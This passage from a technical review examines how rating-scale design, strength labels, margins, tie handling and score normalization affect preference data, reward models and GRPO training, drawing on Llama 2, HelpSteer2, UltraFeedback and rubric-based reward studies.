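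Preston and Colman recommend 7, 9 or 10 levels. They have strong evidence against using two or three levels, but not for preferring seven to five. The repeatability of the five-level scale did not differ significantly from that of any other scale, and none of the scales' correlations with the overall rating differed significantly from one another. People gave the overall rating on a scale from 0 to 100, which may have favoured the 101-level scale.

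In *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025) simulated how the number of levels on a rating scale affects its accuracy. They gave each simulated person a true score, added random error to produce a latent score, and used evenly spaced thresholds to turn it into a level. They then checked how well the levels reproduced the order of the true scores. When the error stayed the same size, accuracy improved up to somewhere between 5 and 10 levels and then stayed flat, even at 100. Finer levels lose less information to rounding, but once the rounding is small compared with the error, adding more levels helps little.

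Sun and colleagues think it more realistic that error grows with the number of levels. A person can tell "very much like me" from "somewhat like me", but may be guessing between 61 and 62 on a scale of 100. They therefore ran three more versions, in which the error grew steadily between 2 levels and 20:

| Growth of error | Error at 2 levels | Error at 20 levels | Best number of levels |
|---|---|---|---|
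| Small | 0.05 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Medium | 0.1 | 1.0 | 5 |
| Large | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |

The errors are in standard deviations of the true scores, so in the last row the error at 20 levels is twice the typical difference between people. Each new level reduces rounding but adds error, and the best number of levels is the point where the added error begins to outweigh the reduction in rounding. Past that point, accuracy levelled off if the error grew only slightly with each level, but fell sharply if it grew a lot.

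Sun and colleagues chose these rates of growth rather than measuring them in people, so a developer cannot use the simulation to choose between 4, 5 and 7 options. The simulation does help explain why experiments disagree, since the rate presumably depends on who is rating, what they are rating and how clearly the labels separate the levels. Sun and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which sliders did worse than six options in a personality test, and a 2024 study in which sliders did better than seven options when people recorded their moods six times a day. Perhaps people have enough attention for fine distinctions when they answer a single question about the present moment.

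The best number of options also depends on the purpose. In Preston and Colman's results, the 101-level scale ranked first for expressing feelings and last for speed, so it would suit a customer with one complaint better than an annotator with thirty seconds per answer.

Experiments also can't easily change only the number of levels. Going from four levels to five adds a midpoint, and Schwarz and Hippler report that many more people take a middle position when the list offers one. Comparing the results then requires converting the ratings to a common scale, and the choice of conversion can change which scale ranks highest. Aniceto, Gena and Vernero (2023), in *The influence of user personality and rating scale features on rating behaviour*, had 203 people rate pictures on scales of 3, 5 or 9 points. They multiplied the 3-point ratings by 5/3 and the 9-point ratings by 5/9, and found that the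 3-point scale produced the highest average. But multiplication turns the lowest rating on the 3-point scale into 1.67, while the lowest on the 5-point scale stays at 1. Rescaling the same averages so that each scale runs from 0 to 1 gives about 0.50 for three points, 0.55 for five and 0.60 for nine, which puts the 3-point scale last.

Most of this research also judges scales by correlations, which can miss partition dependence. If splitting the "moderate" option moves every rater's scores up by a similar amount, the answers keep their order and the correlations barely change, but the share of answers rated at least moderate rises. This is acceptable if a developer only wants to know which of two chatbots is safer and rates both on the same scale. It is a problem if the developer reports how often a chatbot causes moderate harm, and a high retest correlation would not reveal it.

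## Human preference labels and the reward models trained on them

A developer who only wants to know which of two answers is better can have raters compare them directly, without deciding what counts as "moderate". Scale effects return when raters also say how much better the winner is.

### Llama 2's labels and margins

Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023, is a well-documented early case. Annotators wrote a prompt, read two answers and chose one, then labelled their choice "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure" (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). They could not declare a tie. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons and trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

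The training used the Bradley-Terry model, the standard form of the hidden-score models described earlier. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it puts the probability that A beats B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is an answer's hidden score. The reward model supplies the values of r, and its loss for one comparison is

−log σ(d)

where d is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's. The loss is 0.69 when the rewards are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer is 2 points ahead, and 2.13 when it is 2 points behind.

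This loss ignores the strength label. Touvron and colleagues therefore subtracted a margin, m, that depended on the label, which changed the loss to −log σ(d − m). With a margin of 3, the chosen answer has to lead by 3 points before the loss falls to 0.69. They tried a small and a large set of margins, and measured how often the helpfulness reward model gave the higher reward to the answer that annotators had chosen:

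| Label | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, small | Accuracy, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All comparisons | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The margins changed accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points. Accuracy varied much more between labels and was close to chance on the weakest one. This supports the order of the labels, but the margins also space them equally, giving "significantly better" three times the margin of "slightly better". The labels may not be equally spaced. Converting the no-margin accuracies into reward gaps with the Bradley-Terry curve gives 1.33, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.18, so the difference between the top two labels is about twice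 that between the second and third. This is only a rough guide, since accuracy also depends on how well the model has learned.

Other developers have given similar words different numbers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports that the developers of the reward model INF-ORM coded "slightly better", "better" and "much better" as 1, 3 and 10. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that turns four labels into probabilities of 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. These probabilities are equally spaced, but the corresponding reward gaps of 0.62, 1.10, 1.73 and 2.94 are not.

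### The same votes, different rewards

Suppose that 75% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and that everyone, on either side, uses the same strength label. If d is now A's reward minus B's, the average loss is

−0.75 log σ(d − m) − 0.25 log σ(−d − m)

The loss is lowest where 0.75 σ(m − d) = 0.25 σ(m + d). Without a margin, this simplifies to e^d = 3, so the reward gap is 1.10. Llama 2's margins give larger gaps:

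| Label that everyone uses | Gap with small margins | Gap with large margins |
|---|---|---|
| Negligibly better/unsure | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Slightly better | 1.29 | 1.78 |
| Better | 1.52 | 2.71 |
| Significantly better | 1.78 | 3.70 |

In the plain Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 3.70 would mean that 98% of raters prefer A, but 75% do in every row. The gap grows because the margin version is no longer a proper model of votes. If two answers have equal rewards and m is 3, σ(d − m) and σ(−d − m) are each 4.7%, so together they add up to less than 10% instead of 100%.

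In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues instead used strength labels to multiply each comparison's loss by 1, 2 or 3, so one "much better" label counted as much as three "slightly better" labels. If everybody uses the same label, the multiplier cancels out and the gap stays at 1.10.

The choice of weights or margins matters a great deal when the two sides differ in strength of preference. Suppose 75% of raters call A slightly better and 25% call B much better. Weights of 1 and 3 make the two sides equal, so the reward gap is 0. INF-ORM's weights of 1 and 10 put B ahead by 1.20. Llama 2's large margins, with "significantly better" in place of "much better", leave A ahead by 1.71. The winner therefore depends on numbers that the raters did not supply, although a minority with a strong preference may deserve to win.

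### What trained reward models show

These gaps are calculated from the loss alone and assume that the reward model can fit each pair perfectly, but real reward models have to fit many pairs at once. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), reward models that gave each answer a single number predicted similar rewards whether annotators had agreed or disagreed about a pair, although Bradley-Terry would give the disputed pairs smaller gaps. The calculations above show which way the loss pushes a model, but not how far a trained model will move.

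Touvron and colleagues found that adding margins pushed a reward model's rewards toward two separate clusters, one high and one low, and that larger margins did so more strongly. The comparisons and labels were the same, so the numbers that the developers attached to the labels caused the change. This does not show that a different list of labels would have the same effect, because annotators always chose from the same four.

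Accuracy is much less informative. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model with each of the three losses and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The plain and margin versions both scored 91.5, and the weighted version scored 92.7. Chance could move these scores by about half a point.

Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model needs only to rank answers correctly. This is enough if a developer generates several answers to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. But training that raises the average reward over many prompts requires more than a correct ranking, because the sizes of the gaps between rewards then determine which prompts matter most.

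Suppose a training step replaces a worse answer with a "significantly better" one on one prompt, but replaces a "slightly better" answer with a worse one on two others. If 75% of raters agree on each pair, large margins produce a gain of 3.70 in reward and a total loss of 3.56, so training favours the change. Small margins produce a gain of 1.78 and a total loss of 2.57, so training discourages it, even though both reward models would rank every pair the same way. Touvron and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to the change in rewards that margins produce.

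### Ratings against rankings

Developers can also avoid strength labels by having raters score each answer separately and then comparing the scores. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether this gives the same result as a direct comparison. People and GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, rated answers from 1 to 7 and also compared them in pairs, choosing one answer or "equal". The two methods disagreed on 59.4% of the 500 pairs judged by people and 58% of the 42,000 pairs judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo.

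In most of these disagreements, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, which happened on 45% of pairs. People's ratings and comparisons favoured opposite answers on only 14.2% of pairs. Ratings produced more ties than comparisons did (40.8% against 30.9%), as one would expect when two slightly different impressions can round to the same level.

People also disagree when they use the same method. Bansal and colleagues checked how often one annotator's comparison matched the combined verdict of three others, giving half credit when only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7%, and scoring ratings against comparisons in the same way gives 63.1%. The two figures are based on different mixtures of judgments, but they suggest that changing the method added little to the existing disagreement.

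Other results confirm that separate ratings miss small differences. Among pairs of answers with the same helpfulness rating, Wang and colleagues found a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. The gap between separate ratings and direct comparisons can be wider for language-model judges. One judge in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) produced ties on 59.8% of 7,000 pairs when it scored the answers separately, and on 3.9% when it compared them.

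Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts. People judged these picks and randomly chosen answers against answers from an older OpenAI model, using both direct comparisons and separate ratings. Under direct comparison, the randomly chosen answers won 33.9% of the time, the ratings model's picks 39.2%, and the comparison model's picks 45.1%. Under separate ratings, the ratings model's picks improved on random choice by 5 points and the comparison model's by 4.3.

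Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation method favours the model trained on the same kind of feedback. The evidence is good for direct comparison, where the model trained on comparisons had a clear lead. When responses were rated separately, the model trained on ratings led by only 0.7 points, which is too little to mean much with 553 prompts.

Even so, these results from trained reward models are evidence that the form of the feedback can affect which answers a system selects. The cause is less clear, because the two models also differed in their loss functions and in the number of judgments they learned from. The pattern persisted when Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into comparisons before training, so the loss function probably does not fully explain it.

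### Ties, "unsure" and "both are bad"

Llama 2's weakest label applies both when an annotator knows the two answers well and finds them nearly equal and when she can't judge them at all. In either case, the comparison gets a margin of 0 but still counts as a win for the answer she picked.

Wang and colleagues also left out ties, because they wanted annotators to look harder for differences. Their six labels ran from −3 to +3 with no 0, so the two "slightly better" labels are 2 units apart, while all other neighbouring labels are 1 unit apart. They then averaged the three most similar labels for each pair and rounded the result, which produced ties again. If two annotators find the first answer slightly better and one finds the second slightly better, the average of −1, −1 and +1 rounds to 0. About 22% of pairs ended up at 0, and Wang and colleagues excluded them from training.

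Public voting sites offer ties. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses a site where users compare the answers of two chatbots. On this site, 18.7% of votes are ties and another 17.0% are "both are bad". A "both are bad" vote depends on the voter's own standard, which can change. These votes have become more common. After accounting for changes in prompts, models and the interface, the paper attributes the rest of the rise to the voters.

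Analysts then have to decide how to count ties. Suppose chatbot A wins 45 votes, chatbot B wins 35, and 20 are ties. Dropping the ties gives a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.25. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side gives 0.20. A third method assumes that a chatbot wins only when its perceived lead exceeds some threshold, and that smaller differences produce ties. This gives a gap of 0.21 and a threshold of 0.41.

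These differences are small, but they matter most when chatbots are closely matched. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties on Chatbot Arena, a large voting site, are more common between such chatbots. Dropping ties makes these chatbots look easier to tell apart than they are.

### What a different list of labels would change

Partition dependence should not make raters favour either answer when both answers have the same number of labels. If each answer has four labels and every label gets an equal share of the ratings, each answer gets half the total. Splitting one label on each side does not change this. Partition dependence should instead affect which strength labels raters choose and how often they choose ties.

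The linear model from the probability experiments gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. A tie is one of three options if raters can choose only A, B or a tie, and one of seven if each side has three strength levels. If the weight on equal shares is 0.3, moving from three options to seven should lower the share of ties by 5.7 percentage points, even if the answers being compared stay the same. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people chose "equal" for 30.9% of pairs. This is close to a third, but it is weak evidence that raters use the options equally, because the figure also depends on how similar the answers were.

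Reward models still depend on the labels when the margin is removed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as the data grew. However, Meta also filtered out pairs with similar answers. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), Meta kept only the pairs labelled "significantly better" or "better" and treated the two labels alike.

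An annotator's label therefore determines whether her comparison is kept. Splitting "slightly better" in two would reduce the share of labels that are kept from two in four to two in five. With a weight of 0.3, the model predicts that the share of comparisons kept would fall by 3 percentage points. Testing this prediction would require giving comparable raters the same pairs with different lists of labels.

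Liu and colleagues assume that changing the list of options has no such effect. In their method, each label stands for the share of the population that prefers A, such as 0.5 for "same" and 1 for "better". If 80% of people prefer A, the average label should be 0.8 whether raters have two options or five. With three options, 60% of raters might say "better" and 40% "same", which averages 0.8.

Comparing averages would be a poor test of this assumption, because a two-option scale and a five-option scale could give the same average and both be wrong. For example, a pull toward using every option equally, with a weight of 0.3, would lower the average from 0.8 to 0.71 on any symmetric, evenly spaced scale. Liu and colleagues found that finer labels produced more accurate reward models, but one of their formats was the exact share of people who prefer an answer, which no annotator could provide.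 Their experiment shows what finer labels can add when the assumption holds, but does not establish whether real annotators satisfy it.

They also suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer. This gives the label a definite number, but the label then measures how many people would notice a difference instead of how large it is. Almost everybody would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, so an annotator following this instruction would have to give this trivial improvement the strongest label.

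### Learning the spacing from the data

Afsharrad and colleagues avoid choosing the spacing by hand. Their reward model predicts a label from the reward gap between two answers, using thresholds like those that turn an annotator's impression of harm into a severity level. If the gap is d and a label covers the range between thresholds a and b, the probability of that label is

σ(b − d) − σ(a − d)

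Training adjusts the rewards and thresholds together, so "better" can cover a wider range of reward differences than "slightly better". Differences near zero count as ties. Without a further constraint, training could keep lowering the loss by scaling up all rewards and thresholds by the same factor, so Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty for large thresholds.

They compared this way of learning the spacing with margins, weights and probabilities across two datasets, three language models and two benchmarks. Their best version had the highest average score in 7 of the 12 comparisons. On 448 new pairs with seven possible labels, it predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time, compared with 16.1% for a reward model trained with margins and fitted with thresholds afterwards.

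Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the average size of the model's mistakes fell by 87% compared with plain Bradley-Terry. This figure exaggerates the improvement, because the penalty on thresholds also shrinks the rewards. Dividing every reward by ten would reduce the average size of the mistakes by 90% without correcting any of them. The number of mistakes, which does not depend on the scale of the rewards, fell by 35%.

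In a test that bears more directly on scale effects, they moved every training label one level up or down at random, and the average RewardBench score barely changed, from 0.843 to 0.846. They present this as robustness to annotators who consistently overestimate or underestimate strength. But the upward and downward moves roughly cancel out, and a slight preference for A can become a tie or a stronger preference for A, but not a preference for B. A set of scale options that pushed most ratings in the same direction would be a harder test. Learned thresholds could correct for a uniform shift, but less easily for a tendency to use all the options equally that mainly affected pairs raters found hard to judge.

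### How consistently people report strength

Learned thresholds describe an average annotator, and annotators differ widely. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged aesthetic quality in pairs and on a scale from 1 to 5. One annotator gave the extreme scores of 1 or 5 only 10% of the time, while another did so 81% of the time. In the paired task, some never declared a tie, while others declared one in up to a quarter of comparisons. The annotators' rankings still agreed more closely in the paired task than on the 1 to 5 scale.

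*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) had people compare versions of app screens using four labels. Two people agreed on the better version 62.4% of the time, but chose the same label only 38.6% of the time. Part of this drop is inevitable, because four options leave more room for disagreement. Agreement was about the same on a measure that corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses, at 0.25 for the better version and 0.27 for the four labels.

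People are not very consistent with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 cases. When their first label was "slightly better", they preferred the same answer in only 17 of 29 cases. Partly for this reason, the researchers tested their models only on pairs labelled "much better". A sample of 29 is too small to estimate the rate precisely, but the result is consistent with Llama 2's low accuracy on weak preferences.

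*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) proposes a way to avoid numerical strength labels. Annotators say which of two preferences is stronger, and the method infers the margins from those judgments.

### Whether binary choices avoid the problem

A simpler option is to ask annotators only which answer is better. A binary choice has no strength labels to split, gives each answer one option, and requires no margin. The lost information may also seem minor if annotators apply strength labels as inconsistently as these studies suggest.

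Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that binary choices lose important information about how much better one response is than another. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and another has slightly better style on two prompts. Binary choices record one win for the first model and two for the second. They prove that no training method can always find the best model from such data, because the data do not show how to trade a large improvement on one prompt against small ones elsewhere.

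Vote shares can fail to reflect how much better one answer is than another, which weakens the defense of Bradley-Terry that larger differences should produce more lopsided votes. Nearly everyone would choose correct medical advice over incorrect advice, and nearly everyone would also choose an answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with one, so the vote shares would be almost the same even though the first improvement matters far more. Whitfill and Slocum add that most datasets contain only one vote per pair, so there is often no share to measure. Binary data therefore avoid the labels of a rating scale but still rely on an assumption about spacing, which is implicit in the curve that converts votes into rewards.

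Whitfill and Slocum instead asked annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. Unlike strength labels, amounts of money have meaningful distances, since $5 is five times $1. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments, and annotators reported needing only 6% to 10% more time than for a binary choice. A model trained on these amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on binary choices. Some advantage was likely, however, because the first model was tested on the same kind of data it was trained on.

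Measuring preferences in money does not rule out partition dependence. Whitfill and Slocum describe the payments as coming from a fixed budget for all the prompts, and people who divide a fixed sum tend to start from equal shares. An annotator with $100 for ten prompts may start near $10 each and adjust too little, which would understate the difference between the medical error and the spelling mistake. Listing one topic as three prompts instead of one could also raise the total amount assigned to that topic.

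## Numerical quality scores used as training rewards

Developers can also ask raters for quality scores and treat the differences between scores as if they were meaningful, like differences between amounts of money. Two public datasets contain such scores, one from people and one from a language model.

### People's scores in HelpSteer2

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had about 1,000 annotators in the United States rate chatbot answers from 0 to 4 on five qualities. At least three people rated each answer. The team discarded roughly half of all the annotations, many of them because annotators disagreed too much, and kept 10,681 prompts with two answers each:

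| Quality | Mean rating | Standard deviation | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.87 | 1.27 | 1 |
| Correctness | 2.96 | 1.27 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 3.64 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 2.00 | 0.76 | 0.06 |

Coherence ratings are bunched near the top of the scale. Wang and colleagues conclude that newer models easily produce coherent answers, which is plausible, but the scale also hides any differences among very coherent answers because it has no level above 4. This may partly explain why coherence predicts helpfulness less well here than in the older HelpSteer dataset, where coherence had a mean of 3.30 and a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness.

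The reward model learns these ratings by regression, predicting a number for each quality and minimizing the squared difference between that number and the rating. If similar answers get ratings of 2, 3 and 4, the best prediction is their average, 3. Averaging treats ordinal levels as interval data, since answers that half the raters score 1 and half score 3 have the same best prediction as answers that everyone scores 2.

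Wang and colleagues argue that regression has an advantage over Bradley-Terry training. Adding 10 to the rewards of both answers to a prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, so an answer with a reward of 4 on one prompt may be no better than an answer with a reward of 2 on another. Regression fixes the rewards to the 0–4 scale, but this makes them comparable across prompts only if annotators use the scale the same way on every prompt. They are less likely to do so because they rated the two answers to a prompt one after the other, so that they could calibrate one rating against the other. A mediocre answer may then get a 3 beside a terrible one and a 2 beside an excellent one, as range-frequency theory predicts.

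The team also credits regression for part of the reward model's high RewardBench score of 88.8. The same base model scored only 66.1 when they trained it on the original HelpSteer, which has the same five qualities and the same 0–4 scale, so most of the difference must come from better annotations and answers.

Wang and colleagues also turned the ratings into pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They marked the answer with the higher helpfulness score as chosen and dropped ties. This left 7,221 of about 10,150 training pairs, so the five levels failed to separate the answers in 29% of cases. The conversion uses only the order of the levels, so a 4 against a 3 counts as much as a 4 against a 0.

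Reinforcement learning requires one number per answer, so the reward was 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. Coherence has 24% of the total weight, but its influence on the ranking of answers also depends on how much its scores vary. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of the human ratings for that quality reduces coherence's share to about 14%. Adding a level at the top of the coherence scale could spread out its ratings and give coherence more influence at the same weight.

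### GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, as the rater. They took about 64,000 prompts, collected four answers to each from a pool of 17 models, and had GPT-4 score every answer in two ways:

| | Aspect scores | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| What GPT-4 rated | Instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, separately | Overall quality |
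| Scale | 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 |
| Labels | A description of every level | Only "worst" and "best" at the ends |
| Answers shown together | Four | One |

For instruction-following, the five labels were "irrelevant", "partial focus", "partial compliance", "almost there" and "comprehensive compliance". Nothing in these words suggests equal steps.

To train a reward model, Cui and colleagues averaged each answer's four aspect scores and used the averages to make preference pairs. Four answers per prompt give six possible pairs, or about 384,000 across the dataset, of which they used 340,025. Most of the unused 11% were presumably ties. An average of four 5-level scores can take 17 values, which may be why ties were rarer than in HelpSteer2, although the two datasets also contain different answers.

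Cui and colleagues trained another version on the overall scores. Across four sets of human preferences, it agreed with people 69.9% of the time, compared with 71.0% for the aspect version. They suggest that scores for separate aspects are more precise, or that GPT-4 scores more consistently when it sees four answers together. The difference can't be attributed to the 5-level scale, because every feature listed in the table changed at once.

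Averaging UltraFeedback's four aspect scores also involves a value judgment about how much each aspect should count, because different weights can change which response is preferred. Chatbots including Zephyr-7B and Tülu 3 were trained on UltraFeedback. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that when helpfulness conflicts with safety, a single chosen-or-rejected label must favor one over the other.

### A recording error in the overall scores

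In November 2023, developers at Argilla, which makes data-labelling software, sorted UltraFeedback's chosen answers by overall score and found that many with a perfect 10 had scathing critiques from GPT-4. One of the developers, dvsrepo (2023), reported in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* that scores of 1 or less had become 10, 8.0 or 7.5 in the dataset. GPT-4 had judged the answers to be bad, but the scores were recorded wrongly afterwards, so a better rating scale would not have prevented the error.

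The discussion under dvsrepo's report also gives counts of the best answers' overall scores, which seem to be cumulative. If they are, the best answer scored at least 8 on about 42,700 prompts and at least 9 on about 10,000, so on half of all prompts it scored at least 8 but below 9. Around 1,800 best answers had a score of 10 and a clearly negative critique, so nearly a fifth of the scores of 9 or more were probably wrong.

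Argilla switched to the average of the aspect scores. In the documentation for Argilla's chatbot Notus, dvilasuero wrote that this changed the chosen answer for about half of the prompts. The recording error explains little of that, because it affected about 2,000 prompts, or 3%. The rest must come from other differences between the two scoring methods, or from ties among the many overall scores around 8. Notus, which Argilla trained on the new pairs with Zephyr's recipe, beat Zephyr on the benchmark AlpacaEval. The way GPT-4 gave its scores may have contributed to this, but Argilla removed the errors and changed the scores in the same step, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

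### Pooling scores from different scales

A developer who wants to train one regression model on both HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback would usually normalize the scores first. A 3 on HelpSteer2's 0–4 scale becomes 0.75, and an 8 on UltraFeedback's 1–10 scale becomes 0.78.

Linearly rescaling HelpSteer2's human ratings and UltraFeedback's GPT-4 ratings to a common range and pooling them assumes that a 0 from a person and a 1 from GPT-4 describe equally bad answers, that a 4 and a 10 describe equally good ones, and that the levels in between are evenly spaced on both scales. If GPT-4 gives an 8 to answers that people would give a 2, the reward model will learn from the pooled data that UltraFeedback's answers are better than HelpSteer2's. It may even learn to score answers higher when the prompt resembles UltraFeedback's.

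The number of levels also changes how much each dataset matters. After normalization, an error of one level is 0.25 on the 0–4 scale and 0.11 on the 1–10 scale. The squared errors are 0.0625 and 0.0123, so a one-level error adds about five times as much to the squared-error loss on the coarser scale.

Subtracting each dataset's mean and dividing by its standard deviation would make the two sets of scores roughly comparable only if their answers were equally good on average and varied equally in quality. Having the same raters score a few hundred answers on both scales would measure how the scales correspond without relying on these assumptions.

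Comparing answers in pairs avoids most of the problem, because both answers in a pair have scores from the same scale. Cui and colleagues combined UltraFeedback with three sets of human preferences this way and had to rescale only the preference margins.

Scores can also be pooled within a single reward. In one experiment, *EQPO* (2025) adds a normalized 1–5 judge score for reasoning to a 0-or-1 reward for correctness. With equal weights, a wrong answer with the top reasoning score would receive the same reward as a correct answer with the lowest. Leaving scores unnormalized can be worse. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs* (2026) notes that a problem whose scores span thousands of points can outweigh one whose scores span tens, even if the second separates good programs from bad ones more clearly.

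### Rewards normalized within a group of answers

Many developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. Each answer's reward *r* becomes an advantage:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) uses this version, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

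Suppose a judge gives seven answers a score of 4 and an eighth a score of 5. The mean is 4.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the eighth answer gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others gets about −0.38. If all eight scores round to 4, every advantage is 0 and the chatbot learns nothing from the group.

Rounding can decide whether an answer gets a large advantage or none. If the judge's latent score is 4.45 for seven answers and 4.55 for the eighth, the seven round to 4 and the eighth rounds to 5. A difference of 0.1 then gives the eighth answer the largest advantage possible in a group of eight. If the latent scores are instead 3.6 for the seven and 4.4 for the eighth, all eight round to 4, and a difference of 0.8 produces no advantage.

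GRPO cancels out some scale effects. Adding 3 to every score in a group, or multiplying every score by 10, leaves the advantages unchanged. A scale that inflated all ratings equally would therefore distort a developer's reported averages but not the training.

Normalizing scores within a group of answers does not cancel out uneven changes to the scale. If a judge rates four answers poor, fair, fair and good, coded 0, 1, 1 and 2, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. If the scale gains a "fairly good" level between fair and good, "good" is coded 3 and the advantages become −1.15, −0.23, −0.23 and +1.61, even if none of the four answers receives the new rating. Training was neutral toward the two fair answers and now discourages them, although the judge's opinion of all four is the same.

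Finer scales produce fewer ties, but GRPO can then magnify noise. If eight equally good answers get random scores between 79 and 83 out of 100, dividing by the small standard deviation makes these differences as large as real ones. A 5-level scale would probably have given all eight the same score, which would have been correct.

A judge may also leave most of a fine scale unused. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), one judge scored descriptions of a simulated spacecraft's landing and gave 274 of them a 0 and 731 a 9. Its scores tied about half of the pairs, compared with 2.7% when it ranked the same descriptions. In the extreme case, a judge gives a whole group the same score, and *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that it then adds nothing to the ranking.

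Group normalization also removes any absolute standard. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a wrong answer with a reward of −1 in a group that averages −1.125. Before division by the standard deviation, its advantage is +0.125, so training encourages it. In one early batch, 18% of the answers were failures with positive advantages. The paper's method keeps the baseline from falling below the reward that marks a correct answer, here 0, which changes the advantage to −1. The position of scores on the scale then matters again, so a shift that GRPO would cancel could affect training.

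### Rubrics as a source of rewards

A single score for overall quality leaves the judge to decide what matters. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compares rubrics with a baseline of this kind, a score from 1 to 10 that is then normalized. With a rubric, the judge checks a list of criteria, and the reward is usually the points for the criteria the answer meets, divided by the maximum. Four true-or-false criteria give five possible rewards if their points are equal and up to sixteen if they are unequal.

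When the reward is the sum of points across criteria, the division into criteria matters even if the judge makes no mistakes. If one of four equal criteria concerns safety, safety makes up 1/4 of the reward. Splitting it into two criteria, each worth as many points as the others, raises its share to 2/5. The ignorance prior would give the same fractions, but here they come from adding points, not from anyone's judgment, so this is not partition dependence in the psychological sense.

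*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum with a model from educational testing. Each criterion, like an exam question, has its own difficulty and its own power to separate good answers from bad ones, and the model estimates the answer quality that best explains the pattern of passes and failures. Training on this estimate raised the average score across four datasets by 1.7 points over GRPO with summed points. The method may not solve the splitting problem, because standard models of this kind treat the verdicts as independent once quality is known, so two near-copies of a criterion would still count almost twice as much as one.

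A reward that requires an answer to pass the whole rubric is much too coarse. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), such a pass-or-fail reward was above zero for only 21 of 6,000 answers, while two graded versions were above zero for 62.2% of answers. Under the pass-or-fail reward, an answer with a rubric score of 0.92 received zero, and the model learned nothing from any group of six answers that all failed.

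Researchers disagree about partial credit for a single criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) allows 0, 0.5 or 1 for criteria that need a judge. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) started with three levels but converted them to two for training, because judges agreed least with one another and with human experts on "partially satisfied". Dropping the middle level removes an unreliable label, but the conversion then determines whether those answers count as passes or failures.

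### Experiments that change the scale and then train

None of these 2025 and 2026 experiments changes only the judge's scale and then trains a policy (the model that learns from the rewards). Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, where judges gave each rubric criterion either a true/false verdict or a score from 0 to 10. The researchers trained two small language models with GRPO, using two judges, and had a larger model grade the trained models' answers on four tests of medical and scientific questions.

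The 0–10 scale did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons. This is weak evidence, since 16 tosses of a fair coin give at least 10 heads about 23% of the time. The scale did better in seven of eight comparisons with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, but only three of eight with the weaker one. The 0–10 scale also reduced the share of tied answers in all eight training settings, but ties were not a severe problem under true-or-false marking, where only 3% to 8% of groups had eight identical rewards.

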